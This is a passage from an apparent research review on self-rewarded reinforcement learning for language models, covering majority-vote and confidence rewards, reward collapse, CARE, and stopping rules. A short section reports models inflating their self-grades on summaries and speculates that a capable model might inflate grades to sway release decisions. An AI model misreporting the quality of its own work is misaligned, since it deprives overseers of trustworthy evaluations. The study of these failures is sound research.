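| Average log probability | 15.1% around step 50 | 13.9% at step 170 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% around step 40 | 13.3% at step 150 |

A model trained on real test results reached 15.4% at step 100, so the models trained on confidence rewards were competitive early on. By then, however, their responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on test results. Some longer runs instead ended with responses close to the limit of 8,192 tokens. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

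Jin and colleagues also saw responses shrink in models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, though less uniformly in the smaller one. All these models are small by current standards, and none of the three studies shows how much longer a frontier model would last.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that training with majority voting became less reliable with more data, which usually has the opposite effect. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the voting reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

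Wrong votes alone can't explain this. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on two separate tests improved.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of dataset size with a simple mathematical model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The agent's tendency to favor one answer has one part specific to the problem and another shared by all problems, such as a general preference for +.

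Suppose the agent answers + with probability p, and each vote uses three answers. A given + wins unless both of the others are −, so it earns a reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A given − earns one with probability 1 − p². A rewarded + moves the leaning up by 1 − p, and a rewarded − moves it down by p. Averaged over how often each answer occurs, the push towards + is

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)² − (1 − p²)] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

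Now suppose the agent answers + with probability 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in the shared part. If chance raises both probabilities by 0.01, the pushes become 0.052 and −0.044. They no longer cancel, so the shared preference for + grows.

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same small rise gives pushes of 0.067 and −0.076, which reduce the shared preference. A shared preference reinforces itself only while the larger probability is below about 0.79.

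Training gradually makes the agent surer of each answer, which eventually stops this growth. But with N problems, each problem's own part receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared part receives a contribution from every problem. More problems therefore give the shared preference more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096/F₀))

where λ is the strength of the shared part, F₀ is the initial push on a typical problem, and 0.096 is the largest possible push. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.62, F₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulations gave 536. Beyond that number, the agent tended to give the same answer to every problem, with a perfect voting reward and accuracy no better than chance.

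Ding then trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the output, so the network couldn't learn a general preference for either answer, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a general preference back, collapse returned, and it became nearly certain once that preference was strong enough.

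This is good evidence for the mechanism but not a reliable safety test. Predictions based on the initial network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that looked safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. As networks learn, their features change, and so does how much one problem affects another.

The threshold of a few hundred problems therefore does not always hold. Rahman and colleagues' mathematical model improved with 1,024 problems, and confidence rewards failed even with 279 in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

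### When wrong votes cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give the strongest argument for majority voting. A model learns from a whole batch of problems at once, and in their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch, so a wrong vote does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model the same way.

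Suppose each problem contributes a useful push of 0.2 in a common direction and an error of size 1 in a random direction. With 25 problems, the useful pushes add up to 5, and the errors also come to about 5, because the sum of random errors grows only with the square root of their number. With 2,500 problems, the useful pushes add up to 500 and the errors come to about 50. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 2,500, and a larger batch wouldn't help.

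Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the updates produced by votes and by true answers on five models. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. After correcting for the random choice of problems, they found cosines between 0.997 and 1.013, which are indistinguishable from 1.

They also tested other rewards on one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

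| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, about 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |
| Response length | Not applicable | −0.415 |

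Random errors in a fifth of the rewards did not measurably harm the direction of learning, but the same number of errors did serious damage when they consistently favoured short responses over long ones. Self-certainty also favours one kind of response on every problem, which helps explain why it failed more often than voting in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

Similar updates still didn't produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, with 256 problems per step, and tested it on 500 other problems. Voting raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, but to 84.5% with true answers. Voting mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently.

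These results fit the evidence of collapse fairly well. He and colleagues also found that voting matched true answers early on, and their most stable run lasted about 50 times as long as Wilson and colleagues' run. The shared preference Ding described is the kind of error that doesn't cancel out. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues checked for this, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than random errors would. Majority voting therefore looks safe for brief training on varied problems, but nobody has shown that it stays safe beyond that.

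### Separating grades from rewards

The simplest remedy for inflated grades is to stop using them as rewards. In Africa and Ting's experiment, this reduced inflation on summaries, but the grades were still far too high for people to rely on. The remedy also requires an external reward to replace the grades.

Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might understand that people would use its grades to decide whether to release it. It could then have a reason to inflate them even if they never affected its reward. The experiment didn't test this.

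### Masking wrong votes and buying true answers

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) excluded from training every problem on which the vote was wrong. This kept three Qwen3 models stable where ordinary voting led to collapse. The result shows that wrong votes drive the collapse in large-scale training, but the method isn't a practical remedy, because finding the wrong votes requires the true answers.

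A developer could instead pay for a few true answers. Wang and colleagues value a true answer by how much it would change the advantages of the model's responses. In the example where the true answer is 12, GRPO's rescaled advantages from the vote are +1 for each 15 and −1 for the rest. The advantages from the true answer are +1.29 for each 12 and −0.77 for the rest. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight responses had been correct, the true advantages would all have been zero and the distance would have been only 2.8. A true answer is therefore worth more when the model already finds it some of the time.

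The developer can't calculate this distance before buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two small networks to help. One estimates whether each vote is right, and the method keeps the 10% to 25% of votes that look most reliable. The other estimates the distance for the remaining problems, and the method buys true answers where it expects the distance to be largest. It drops all the other problems. These are average scores on six mathematics tests, with true answers for 20% of the problems in the two middle rows:

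| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes plus true answers for random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen problems barely changed the scores and did not prevent collapse, because training still used all the wrong votes on the other problems. The model did better when it learned from those true answers alone. Choosing the problems carefully seems to give most of its benefit only when doubtful votes are also discarded. With true answers for 40% of the problems, CARE matched full supervision on the smallest model.

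Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and logic puzzles, where a true answer is easy to define. For a task such as summarisation, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a true answer.

### Stopping in time

Since the early gains are real, a developer could stop before the decline. Jin and colleagues tested this by switching from self-certainty to real test results and training for 40 more steps. Switching at step 50 gave a score of 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using test results throughout. Switching at step 80 gave only 12.5%, and at step 105 only 12.0%. Token-level entropy did less lasting damage, and switching from it at step 105 still gave 14.8%. Even an early switch was no better than using test results from the start, so its only benefit was to postpone the work of writing tests.

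The right moment to stop training varies with the model, the reward and the settings. He et al. propose measuring the model collapse step, the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. With settings that speed up collapse, it ranged from step 14 to 195 across seven models. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training with true answers, so the measure can help developers choose a model, using less than a fifth of the computation of full training. The collapse step comes much too late to serve as a stopping rule. Its definition also compares the rewards with true ones, although He et al. describe the measure as needing no true answers.

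A safer approach is to hold out some problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy on them stops improving. Shrinking responses and growing repetition are useful warnings that can be detected without known answers. Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for a training reward that has levelled off while test scores stay flat.

Other changes mostly delay the problem. In Jin and colleagues' study, penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy slowed the decline under self-certainty but didn't stop it. Ding rewarded the network for varying its answers across problems. This prevented it from giving the same answer every time, but its answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

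Better preparation can help more. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked reasoning before introducing majority voting. The model then improved, especially if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only their final solutions didn't produce this benefit. People or other models had to supply the reasoning, so this preparation moves some of the supervision to an earlier stage.

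### Checking answers instead of measuring confidence

A model can judge its own work more reliably when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. In one study, He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve these puzzles and then judge their own solutions in response to a separate prompt, with the judgement serving as the reward.

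Both models did much better than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as it found solutions that its own checks wrongly accepted. Accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. The method depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

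Here too the agent supplied its own reward, but because the puzzles were arithmetic, its judgements were clearly right or wrong. A short program could check the same puzzles perfectly, which would make the reward external and prevent the model from earning it with wrong answers. No such program exists for summaries, the task on which Africa and Ting's models overrated themselves most.
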